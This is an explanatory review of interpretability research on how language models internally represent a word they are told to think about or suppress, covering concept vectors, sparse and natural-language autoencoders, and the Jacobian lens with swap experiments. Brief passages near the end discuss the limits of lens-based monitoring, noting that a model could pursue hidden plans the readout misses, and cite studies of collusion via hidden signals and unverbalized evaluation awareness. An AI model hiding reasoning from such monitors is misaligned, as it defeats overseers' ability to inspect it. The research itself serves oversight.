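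The band is wide because Gemma's concept vectors overlap heavily. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how Gemma 3 27B detects concept vectors that researchers add to its residual stream. It reports that the cosines between pairs of concept vectors had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. Cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.014 in Gemma's 5,376 dimensions, and 0.281 in a space of only 13 dimensions. A residual vector that lines up with one concept vector will therefore line up, positively or negatively, with many others.

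The band shows how much scores vary between words, whereas the instruction changes the score of one word. Suppose "lantern" scores 0.05 with no mention and 0.08 under "think", and unrelated words have a standard deviation of 0.10. Both scores are inside the band. But if the rise averages 0.03 across 50 sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.01, that average is 21 standard errors above zero. The researcher on Gemma therefore subtracted the no-mention score for each word and sentence. The average difference under "think" began to grow at about layer 30 and levelled off above layer 40.

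Some of the contrast with Claude may come from how the results are plotted. In the methods notes, Lindsey defines error bars as standard errors of the mean but does not state what the shaded bands around the layer curves represent. A standard error over 50 words is about a seventh of the standard deviation. If the bands show standard errors, the curves for Gemma and Claude would look much alike.

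In Gemma, concept vectors built from "Tell me about" prompts were poor at distinguishing text about a concept from unrelated text. The researcher built a second set from the residual vectors at the concept word in four short sentences, such as one in which someone wrote an essay about it. The instruction shifted the score in the same direction with both sets, but generally by more with the second. The results above come from the second set.

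Two other tools separated the conditions far more clearly. One was a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that rewrites a residual vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. For each word, the researcher selected up to five features that responded more to that word than to others. The features for "blood" had labels such as "blood and bleeding conditions", though one was about ancestry. They were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think". Of the four layers tested, layer 40 had the strongest response and layer 16 had nearly none. The researcher checked only a few of the selections by hand and gave no average over all the words, so these results are examples rather than a measured effect size.

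The other tool was a *natural-language autoencoder*, which turns a single residual vector into an English description. The researcher used it to decode the vector at every token of the copied text, for eight words and 16 sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word. The researcher needed a judge because the descriptions often paraphrased the word, such as "crimson stain" for "blood".

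| Rating (0 to 100) | Under "think" | Under "don't think" | With no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 54.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Mean of the highest rating in each response | 91.4 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

The measures give different effect sizes partly because they respond differently to a small shift. The cosine includes everything in the residual vector that lines up with the concept vector, even contributions from unrelated content. A feature of a sparse autoencoder stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a modest but consistent shift can switch it on. The decoder can mention only a few topics. Its ratings show that the conditions are easy to tell apart, but a mean rating of 54.4 does not imply that the word takes up half of the residual stream. The decoder can also add embellishments. For one token of the sunset sentence, it described a literary meditation on blood and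 mortality.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of the wide band by comparing each word's score only with the same word's score under a different instruction. The paper studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers showed the model a picture of an object and had it produce the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a", followed by the object's name. The prompt also told it to imagine a different object, told it not to think about that object, or gave no further instruction. At layers 37 to 61, the different object scored higher under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95 to 99 per cent of 150 concepts. For a third, unrelated object, the figure ranged from 35 to 59 per cent.

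Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison with directions built from the model's processing of pictures, without any "Tell me about" prompt. "Imagine" still gave the higher score for 85 to 93 per cent of concepts at layers 37 to 53. So the effect does not depend on concept vectors built from that prompt, which might mainly capture a plan to answer a question. Their main model was again Gemma 3 27B, so this is only a second way of measuring the effect in the same model. They describe the test as brief.

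### Rewards, mentions and "don't think"

The score might respond to any encouraging phrase near the word, even if the model doesn't treat the phrase as an instruction. In one of two tests of this, Lindsey replaced the instruction with a consequence. The prompts said that if the model thought about the word while writing, it would be rewarded or punished, the user would be happy or sad, or the user would donate to charity or to terrorist organisations. In Opus 4.1, the reward and punishment prompts had much the same effect as direct instructions. In the 14 open-weight models, the gap was somewhat smaller with consequences than with direct instructions.

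The other set only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "There is no such thing as aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. One of these prompts changed only one word of the reward prompt, from "If you think about" to "If I think about", so that the user was the one who might think about aquariums. This also weakened or removed the gap in Opus 4.1, so the effect seems to depend on the model being the one who is supposed to think of the word.

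These comparisons measure the gap between positive and negative wording, not how much merely mentioning the word raises both scores. The Gemma replication gives some evidence on this, because it compares a "don't think" prompt, which contains the word, with a prompt that doesn't. The score was barely higher under "don't think" than with no mention, and the increase was at least ten times smaller than under "think". So mentioning the word was not enough to raise its score much in Gemma, unless the negation cancelled an effect that a neutral mention would have had.

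Claude models behave somewhat differently. Lindsey found that most still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it. This recalls the "white bear" effect in psychology, in which people who try not to think of a white bear find the thought harder to avoid. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports no consistent evidence for the strong form of the effect, in which a suppressed word would be more accessible than one the prompt simply mentions. Concepts were easiest to recover from the model's hidden states after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress them, and far harder when the prompt did not contain them.

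The task may explain part of the difference from Gemma. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models not to mention a word and then added distracting text. The word became more accessible immediately after the instruction. This rebound was stronger when the distracting text was longer or carried meaning, while repetition helped suppress the word. Copying a short sentence from the prompt is a form of repetition, so it may make it unusually easy to keep a word out of the residual stream.

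The concept vector may also miss traces of a word that remain after a model is told not to think about it. A reader of the post on the 25-model benchmark pointed out that a model told not to think about bread may store something like "topic to avoid: bread", which could lie along a different direction from "topic: bread". *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* reports that "don't think" returned the signal to its no-instruction level in almost every model but rarely pushed it below. A score at that level means that the residual stream does not resemble the state before a reply about bread, but the model may still have kept a record of the word.

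### Words that fade before the output

In Opus 4.1, the word's score fell back to baseline by the final layer, but in all the Claude 3 models it was still above baseline there. Lindsey calls the first pattern "silent" and the second a "motor impulse", like an urge to speak that a person holds back. The Claude results suggest that newer models are better at separating thinking about a word from saying it.

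The open-weight models only partly follow this pattern. Silent representations were clearest in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the two largest Qwen models in the replication. Some Gemma and smaller Qwen models had a similar but much smaller drop near the end, and no version of Tulu 3 had silent representations on average. Results also varied by word within a single model. In Qwen3-14B, the representation of "mirrors" returned to baseline by the final layer, but that of "denim" did not. A representation that lasts to the final layer does not necessarily change the text. The Qwen and Gemma models still gave the correct copy a high probability.

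Lindsey suggested that the word fades because a more capable model is more confident about the next token, whose representation then outweighs everything else in the late layers. The researchers who studied the 14 models tested this. For each word, they estimated the layer at which its score declined and the layer at which the logit lens became confident of the correct next token. They included only words whose score, measured as the excess over unrelated words, fell by more than 10 per cent from its peak. If confidence displaced the word, the two layers should have been correlated.

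The correlation was weak. It was slightly positive and statistically significant in only two models when confidence was measured by the probability of the correct token, and it was not significant in any model when confidence was measured by entropy. But confidence usually formed before the word declined, as Lindsey's explanation requires.

However, the layer at which the correct token's probability rose varied little between words. It varied by only 0.5 to 3.8 layers, depending on the model, while the layer at which words declined varied by 4.5 to 16.4. This is expected, since every word was paired with the same sentences and therefore the same correct tokens. The result shows that confidence cannot explain why "mirrors" fades and "denim" persists, but it is weaker evidence about why words fade at all. Comparing easy and difficult tokens within a sentence would be a better test.

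A concept vector may also be a poor measure at the final layer. Researchers record it just before the reply begins, when the final layer mainly holds a prediction of the reply's first token. If a model starts its answer to "Tell me about mirrors" with "Mirrors", the final-layer concept vector points towards that word. But if it starts every such answer with "I'd be happy to", the vector contains little of the word, and the score could be near baseline even if "mirrors" were still strongly represented. So some of the difference between silent models and the others could come from how they begin their answers. The unembedding row avoids this problem because its score at the final layer corresponds directly to the word's logit.

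### Control, attention or the next word?

Lindsey presented the experiment as a test of "intentional control of internal states", but added that the mechanism might not require introspection. Some later results look like control. In the 25-model benchmark, most models produced a stronger signal with each increase in the intensity at which they were told to think about a word, on a scale from 1 to 4. They could also raise the signal mainly at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, most reliably at the end. When the researchers replaced copying with increasingly difficult algebra problems, the signal stayed above the no-instruction level, and thinking about the word did not make the answers less accurate.

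This ability has limits. Asking a model to think "intensely" strengthened the signal in some models and weakened it in others. None of the 25 models could restrict the word to a layer named in the instruction. A model can learn what "at the end of the sentence" means from ordinary text, but it can't learn from that text to connect "layer 30" with its own thirtieth layer. Two Qwen3 models also failed to lower a deception probe's score when told to. The basic effect appeared in a model with only 270 million parameters, so it probably doesn't require an elaborate ability to monitor and adjust internal states.

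The reader who raised the possibility of an "avoid bread" direction also argued that the benchmark might not measure control. On this view, the model stores a description of its task, such as "side topic: bread, strength: 4", and the scores vary because different prompts produce different descriptions. The researchers replied that such a description was within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. The disagreement is partly about the word "control", but it also affects what to expect in other settings. If the scores only reflect the current task, a model that changes them on request may be unable to change them in pursuit of some other goal.

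Lindsey's own explanation is simpler and relies on attention. In the copying task, the word can reach the copied sentence only through attention, so the open question is what determines how strongly the later positions attend to it. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, attend a little to nearly everything in the prompt and so carry a trace of the word forward. The model may also estimate how much attention a token or sentence should get and tag it by changing its key. "Think about" would produce a tag that increases attention from certain heads, and "don't think about" would produce one that reduces it. A promised reward or punishment could work the same way.

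Even a modest tag would greatly change how much attention a word receives. If "lantern" starts with 2.5 per cent of the attention, a tag that raises its match score by 3 increases its share to 34 per cent, while one that lowers the score by 3 reduces it to 0.13 per cent. This mechanism would also help explain why "don't think" returns a word to baseline but not below it. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a head that copies "lantern" forward can reduce its contribution only to zero. Pushing the word below baseline would require another component to write the opposite of the word's direction.

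Attention-tagging fits the lack of a trend with size, since even a small transformer can learn to attend more to important words. Lindsey expects that the mechanism developed for common requests to write about a topic, and that "think about" uses it too. There is little direct evidence for the tags. Mann and colleagues traced part of the circuit in their experiment and found a few middle-layer attention heads that amplified the forbidden word while early layers suppressed it. Specific heads can therefore strengthen a word from the prompt, but in that experiment they did so after an instruction that should have had the opposite effect. A more direct test would block attention from the copied sentence to "lantern" one head at a time. If the tagging explanation is right, the heads that matter when the model is told to "think" of the word should also matter when it is promised a reward, and they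 should attend to the word much less when it is told "don't think".

The position of the peaks in Gemma suggests that the secret word is also a suppressed candidate for the next word. Although Lindsey had seen no pattern in Claude, the Gemma replication found that scores were highest on tokens that the secret word could plausibly follow, such as "the", "of" and "in". For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". The autoencoder features for "blood" were strongest in the same places. On this reading, the instruction to think about blood makes the model more likely to write "blood" wherever it would fit, but the word that the model has to copy remains more likely. Gemma occasionally worked the secret word into the sentence, which is consistent with this. Lindsey also acknowledges that the raised scores could be a by-product of an intention to write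 related words, although the instruction to write nothing else was meant to prevent such an intention.

The next-word account is compatible with attention-tagging, which only concerns how the word reaches a position. But the pattern in Gemma comes from one sentence, averaged over 35 words, and the larger benchmark suggests another cause. Across 20 models, the effect was strongest on punctuation and on determiners such as "the", and weaker on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The next-word account fits determiners well but punctuation less well, because a bare noun such as "bread" rarely follows a comma. The researchers attribute the pattern to spare capacity in the residual vector, which the copying task constrains less at a comma or a determiner than at a content word.

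The experiment with pictures cannot show which of these accounts is right. Its fixed sentence has "of a" just before the object's name, so the name of the imagined object could also go there, and the researchers averaged the score over the whole sentence. Silent representations are also inconclusive, because although a candidate for the next word would normally gain strength towards the output, the last layers of Opus 4.1 might remove it once the correct token is the top prediction.

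All 50 of Lindsey's words are nouns, so they all fit after "the". Testing verbs could distinguish the two accounts, because "They watched the" cannot continue with "arrive". If a model told to think about "arrive" had no peak after "the", that would favour the next-word account, while a peak as high as the one for "blood" would favour the spare-capacity account.

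## Reading and changing the held word with the Jacobian lens

The scores for "aquariums" and "blood" in the copying experiments came from concept vectors. Much of a concept vector may have nothing to do with saying the word, and a raised score does not show that the model uses the word for anything. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, which gives every token a direction that reflects its effect on the model's output. Researchers can read the residual stream along this direction, and they can also change the stream along it to see whether the model's answers change.

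### From a small nudge to a word direction

Suppose a researcher nudges the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small vector $\delta$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual vector at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. If the nudge is small enough, the shift is linear:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

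The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the *Jacobian*. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit change in one coordinate of the earlier vector. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes the matrix with one backward pass for each coordinate of the final vector. *JLence*, a reimplementation for small Qwen and Gemma models, computed Jacobians that matched the effects of actual small nudges to within 1 or 2 per cent in its programmer's tests.

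A Jacobian from a single text reflects what the model is doing with a concept in that text, as well as its general tendency to put the concept into words. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over source positions, over the same and all later output positions, and over a thousand 128-token sequences that resemble pre-training data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

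This gives one $d \times d$ matrix per layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. The remaining step is to apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix:

$$\operatorname{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. This approximation is reasonable near the output because each layer adds to the stream. The final vector is $h_\ell$ plus all the later updates, so its Jacobian at the same position is the identity plus a term that the logit lens ignores, the effect of $h_\ell$ on those updates.

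A model with two dimensions shows what this can miss. Suppose the later layers read the first coordinate and add three times its value to the second, and the unembedding direction for "lantern" is $u = (0, 1)$. If layer $\ell$ stores "lantern" as $h = (1, 0)$, the cosine with $u$ is zero and the logit lens misses the word. The Jacobian and the corrected direction are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = J^{\top} u = (3, 1)$$

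and the cosine between $h$ and $v$ is 0.95.

A researcher who already knows the secret word needs only its direction $v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$ and can use $\cos(h, v_w)$ as the score. With the normalisation gain folded into $u_w$, the lens logit is

$$z_w = \sqrt{d}\;\lVert v_w \rVert\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert J_\ell h \rVert}\,\cos(h, v_w)$$

The middle factor equals 1 for the logit lens. For the Jacobian lens, it is the same for every word at a given position but varies between positions, so a word's cosine can rise from one token to the next while its lens logit falls.

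### What the correction gains

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the *tuned lens*, which also applies a linear map at each layer, but one that is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. They used six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out an intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and recorded how high each lens ranked that word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantially on rhyming verse, typing errors, arithmetic and questions in other languages. The tuned lens did worst, and recovered almost none of the intermediate words in the associations and the verse.

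One of the factual questions had the answer "red" and the intermediate step "Mars". From the early middle layers upwards, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below 58 per cent of the model's depth it gave only fragments such as "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent onwards. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains this early answer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write. A trained map like the tuned lens learns to predict what the model will probably represent at the last layer, including associations that later layers have not yet computed. The Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation.

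The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage. Someone looking for a held word wants to find more than the next token. Nanda notes that a version of the lens limited to the output at the current position only slightly outperformed the logit lens on these tests, so most of the gain comes from including later tokens.

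In Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between a token's raw unembedding row and its Jacobian-lens direction is near zero at about 38 per cent of the model's depth and reaches about 0.7 some 20 points deeper. A raw-row score from the early middle layers therefore measures something almost unrelated to the Jacobian-lens score. The lens needs little data, since it beat both rival methods with as few as ten prompts.

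### Citrus fruits and a painting

In a copying test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to "concentrate on citrus fruits" while writing "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", the middle token of "crookedly". The top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. The readout at intermediate layers also contained "fruit", "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", which describe the side task.

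The instruction named a category, so the model had to supply "orange" itself. Even if attention brought "citrus" forward from the prompt, some layer had to turn it into a particular fruit. This is clearer with another instruction, to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the readout began with "arithmetic" and "math", then showed "nine" and, at still later layers, "seven". Nine is an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the copy.

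The choice of token also helps test whether a held word is just a suppressed candidate for the next word. After "crook", the only sensible continuation is "edly", so "orange" does not fit. The appearance of "orange" in the lens readout there suggests that the model holds the word separately from its next-token prediction. However, this is a single displayed example, and the lens includes effects on later tokens, so the model could still be inclined to write "orange" a little further on.

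In the final layers, the readout for both tasks switched to "edly". This resembles the silent representations that Lindsey found in Claude Opus 4.1, but a ranked list can't show whether "orange" had returned to baseline. The next token, "edly", could have ranked above "orange" by scoring much higher, even if "orange" was still above baseline.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran many trials of three kinds: thinking of a member of a category, working out an expression, and counting the characters in a line while reading it. In the first two, a trial counted as positive if the target was the top lens word at any layer and position. A ten-token sentence sampled at 25 layers gives 250 chances per trial, but the target almost never appeared without an instruction, so chance doesn't explain the results. With the instruction "think about", the target appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and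 larger models tended to have higher rates. With "ignore", the rate was much lower but still above zero.

The trend with size differs from the results for concept vectors, where the gap between "think" and "don't think" was usually larger in older Claude models and did not grow with size in the open-weight models. The tasks may partly explain the difference. A larger model is more likely to get the sum or the character count right, and a model that gets it wrong can't place the correct number at the top of the readout. The measures also differ, and a word can rank first more often without its average cosine increasing.

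### Ignoring a word, not thinking of it, and merely reading it

The above-zero rate under "ignore" agrees with Lindsey's finding that most Claude models still represented a word above baseline when told not to think about it. Gurnee and colleagues found that more direct prohibitions, such as "Don't think about X", suppressed the word less well than "ignore". They also tested 40 concepts, 30 of them famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly in every trial, and in nearly every trial the concept was among the top five lens words for at least one copied token, whether the model was told to think about it or not to.

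A difference in scoring may explain why this seems to contradict the results from Gemma 3 27B, where the score under "don't think" was barely higher than with no mention of the word. The Claude test counts a word as present if it reaches the top five at one token and one layer, which would hardly affect an average over a whole sentence. The word may appear briefly in both models despite the instruction. The natural-language autoencoder's ratings for Gemma fit this, since the highest rating in a "don't think" response was on average well above the overall mean. Famous names may also be harder to suppress than the ordinary nouns in Lindsey's list.

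After assistant training, Sonnet 4.5's readout also included "damn" on 82 per cent of "don't think" trials and words beginning with "fail" on 93 per cent, compared with 30 and 17 per cent in the base model. Neither kind of word appeared on "think" trials. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a sign that the assistant model registers its failure to suppress the concept. They acknowledge that the instruction might produce these words whether or not suppression fails.

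A bare mention raises the lens readout almost as much as "focus" does, and this is compatible with Lindsey's finding that positive and negative mentions differ little, because both kinds of mention can raise the score by a similar amount. Suppose "aquariums" scores 0.01 with no mention, 0.07 after either kind of mention, 0.08 under "think" and 0.03 under "don't think". Each kind of mention then raises the score by 0.06, with no difference between them, while the two instructions differ by 0.05.

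In this invented example, most of the gap between the instructions comes from "don't think". It lowers the score by 0.04 from its level after a mention, while "think" raises it by only 0.01. If real models behave this way, the copying experiments are mainly evidence that models can suppress a word they have just read, and weaker evidence that they can activate one when told to. This would also explain why Gemma's score under "don't think" was so close to the no-mention level. Suppression can't be the whole explanation, since most of the 25 open-weight models in the activation-control benchmark raised the signal further when the prompt asked for more intensity, and "nine" was not in the prompt.

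These results don't establish the strong form of the white bear effect, because Gurnee and colleagues compare their "ignore" rate with the rate under no instruction, not with the rate after a plain mention. A plain mention activates the word almost as often as "focus" does, and "ignore" activates it far less often, so an instruction to ignore a word seems to reduce its activity, though not to zero.

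### Swapping Soccer for Rugby

A readout can't show whether the model uses the word. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the residual stream. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the lens directions of the source and target words. The swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything in $h$ that is perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

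The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions for related words overlap. Let the direction for "Soccer" be (1, 0, 0), the direction for "Rugby" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and $h = (3.3, 0.4, 2)$. The inner products of $h$ with these directions are 3.3 and 2.3, so by that measure "Rugby" would be about 70% as active as "Soccer". The pseudoinverse instead gives weights of 3 and 0.5, because $h$ is 3 times the Soccer direction plus 0.5 times the Rugby direction plus a perpendicular part, (0, 0, 2). Swapping the weights and keeping the perpendicular part gives (2.3, 2.4, 2).

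The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions at every token, it answered "Rugby". They also tested swaps across 14 categories, using targets that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The swaps brought the target into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

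This result alone proves little about whether the model uses the held word, because the lens direction for "Rugby" is defined as one that makes the model more likely to write "Rugby". Tasks in which the swapped word is not the answer provide better evidence. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, but after a swap from "spider" to "ant" it answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer matching the new word in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

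Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the direction for "ant" simply contains some of the direction for "6". They swapped the intermediate words and, separately, the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the number.

In another set of swaps, the researchers took prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak" and replaced France with another country in the lens coordinates. They did the same for months, animals and number words. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps were more successful when the residual stream had a higher cosine with the original word's lens direction before the swap. Countries had the highest cosines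 and number words the lowest. So, at least in these tasks, the cosine score gives some indication of how strongly the model relies on a word.

A word can rank high in the readout even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it. Copying is similar in that the sentence about the painting doesn't depend on "orange", so replacing "orange" with "lemon" should leave the copy unchanged. The replacement would show up only if someone later asked the model which fruit it had in mind.

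### Injecting "lightning" and splitting the concept vector

The "lightning" experiment tested that kind of delayed report. The prompt told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to report what it noticed. When the researchers injected nothing but supplied the start of a positive report, the model's most likely choice was "elephant", which also ranked high in the lens over the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected that the model was drawing its report from the positions in that message. They added the lens direction for one of 100 other concepts at those positions, and the model named the injected concept in most trials.

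Attention has to carry such a word from the user's message to the report. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that relayed lens directions most strongly and faithfully. Switching them off cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

Would any direction for the concept work as well? The researchers split each concept vector into its best combination of 16 lens directions, which accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and everything left over. They scaled both parts to the same length and repeated the swaps from the sport experiment:

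| Direction used for the swap | Target among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure Jacobian-lens directions | 88% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remaining part of the concept vector | 5% |

The 5 per cent fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values. So the remaining part seems to have worked only by making later layers write the word back along the lens directions.

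The experiment compares the two parts at equal length, so it shows that lens-aligned directions are far more effective per unit of length, but not how much of an unaltered concept vector's effect comes from each part. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so matching the lengths strengthens it almost fourfold relative to the other part.

This makes the copying results that used concept vectors harder to interpret. A high score for "aquariums" could come almost entirely from the part of the concept vector that contributes little to naming the word. Finding out whether it does would require scoring both kinds of direction on the same prompts.

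The sport experiment also favours lens directions by design, since it scores the tokens that define them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the split on 90 two-step questions, with vectors built from varied prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. Swapping the lens-aligned part changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials, about the same as swapping pure lens directions. Swapping the rest of the vector changed it on 28 per cent, which dropped to 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens coordinates fixed. The lens-aligned part has a smaller advantage here than in the sport experiment, but it still has one when the swapped word is not the answer.

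### Which layers, and how many words?

The lens gives useful readouts only between about 38 and 92 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's depth. Below this range, the top words are mostly noise. Within it, the same word tends to stay near the top across neighbouring tokens. Above it, the readout tracks the next token.

The lower edge could mean that the early layers hold no words in a reportable form, or that the lens can't read the form they use. A test without the lens gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the residual vector moved gradually as the proportions changed. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it switched abruptly from one country to the other.

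Within the band, a typical residual vector contains about 25 lens directions above chance level, which together explain less than 10 per cent of its variance and do not represent 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the top 25 at any comma, counting words that appeared at any layer in the band. At a single layer, only one or two were. When the list was of animals, nearly all of a family of 80 animal words appeared in the readout, including animals the model had not yet read. If colours followed, the first one displaced most of the animals.

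A secret word that doesn't appear at one layer and token may appear at the next layer or token, so a single reading is weak evidence that the word is absent. Sonnet 4.5 could hold two concepts at the same token when told to, but it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic silently while holding another concept. Writing a demanding text might therefore stop a model from holding the secret word, but copying a short sentence probably wouldn't.

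Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens-aligned part of the stream to the *global workspace*, a proposed limited-capacity system in the brain whose contents many processes can use. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), welcome the parallel and add that, on their theory, a conscious machine would also need to monitor itself. Nanda offers no strong opinion on the analogy. The results of the readings and swaps do not depend on it.

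### What the lens can miss

Like the unembedding matrix, the lens is restricted to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. Word fragments are ambiguous here too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which could be the beginning of "photoperiodism". Gurnee and colleagues propose an extension for longer words and phrases but expect that others can improve it. Even if every concept were named perfectly, the readout would be an unordered list. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts.

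Information can also guide the text without appearing in the lens readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model could likewise avoid a forbidden word through a well-practised routine that the lens does not detect, so Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the readout is enough to catch every hidden plan.

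### Replications and criticisms

Nanda reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and finds the evidence for some shared internal working memory convincing. The results were less clear than in Claude on some prompts, where swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word. This weakens the argument from depth for those prompts. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. The errors should matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error. Nanda was surprised that "think" and "don't think" gave different readouts and had no good explanation.

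*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) independently tests the swap on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model had to decode a hidden signal, and exchanging the lens coordinates of two possible readings at 1.25 times the normal strength changed one reading to the other in 57 per cent of cases. The rate was 2 per cent without a swap and at most 2 per cent with random pairs of tokens. An exact exchange achieved 30 per cent.

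Murphy and Brostow also compared lens directions across the model families whose unembedding rows agreed at 0.64, and found that the directions agreed at 0.78 in late layers. Random noise would not raise the agreement, so averaging the Jacobian seems to bring out structure that different models share. This comparison does not test whether a model is holding a word.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens is less certain in models other than Claude. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which the open model Minerva-7B seemed to encode something that it did not output. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts, including all 21 that the logit lens found. The four extra prompts are too few to show that the Jacobian lens is better (two-sided p = 0.125). In the early layers, each lens found several prompts that the other missed, which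 looks like noise.

The LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, with both 30 and 150 sequences. The answer ranked 11,184th at the earliest layer and reached single digits only at the last. Gurnee and colleagues would predict some of this, since their lens was also the worst at anticipating the model's output. But the post also reports that the lens did worse on a second measure, on which it should in theory do better. Too few sequences is an unlikely cause, since ten were enough in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may be too small. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between models' lens directions rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

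The post also discusses a LessWrong commenter's suggestion that the readout partly reflects how common each token is. The no-mention baseline corrects for this when the researcher knows the secret word, but it is a bigger concern when someone scans the top of the list for an unknown word.

An auditor looking for a state such as suspicion or intent has to choose which words to look for, whereas an experimenter who put "lantern" in the prompt already knows the word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a specially trained model would write a marker. Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717 with the same model and lens, so the difference came from the choice of words.

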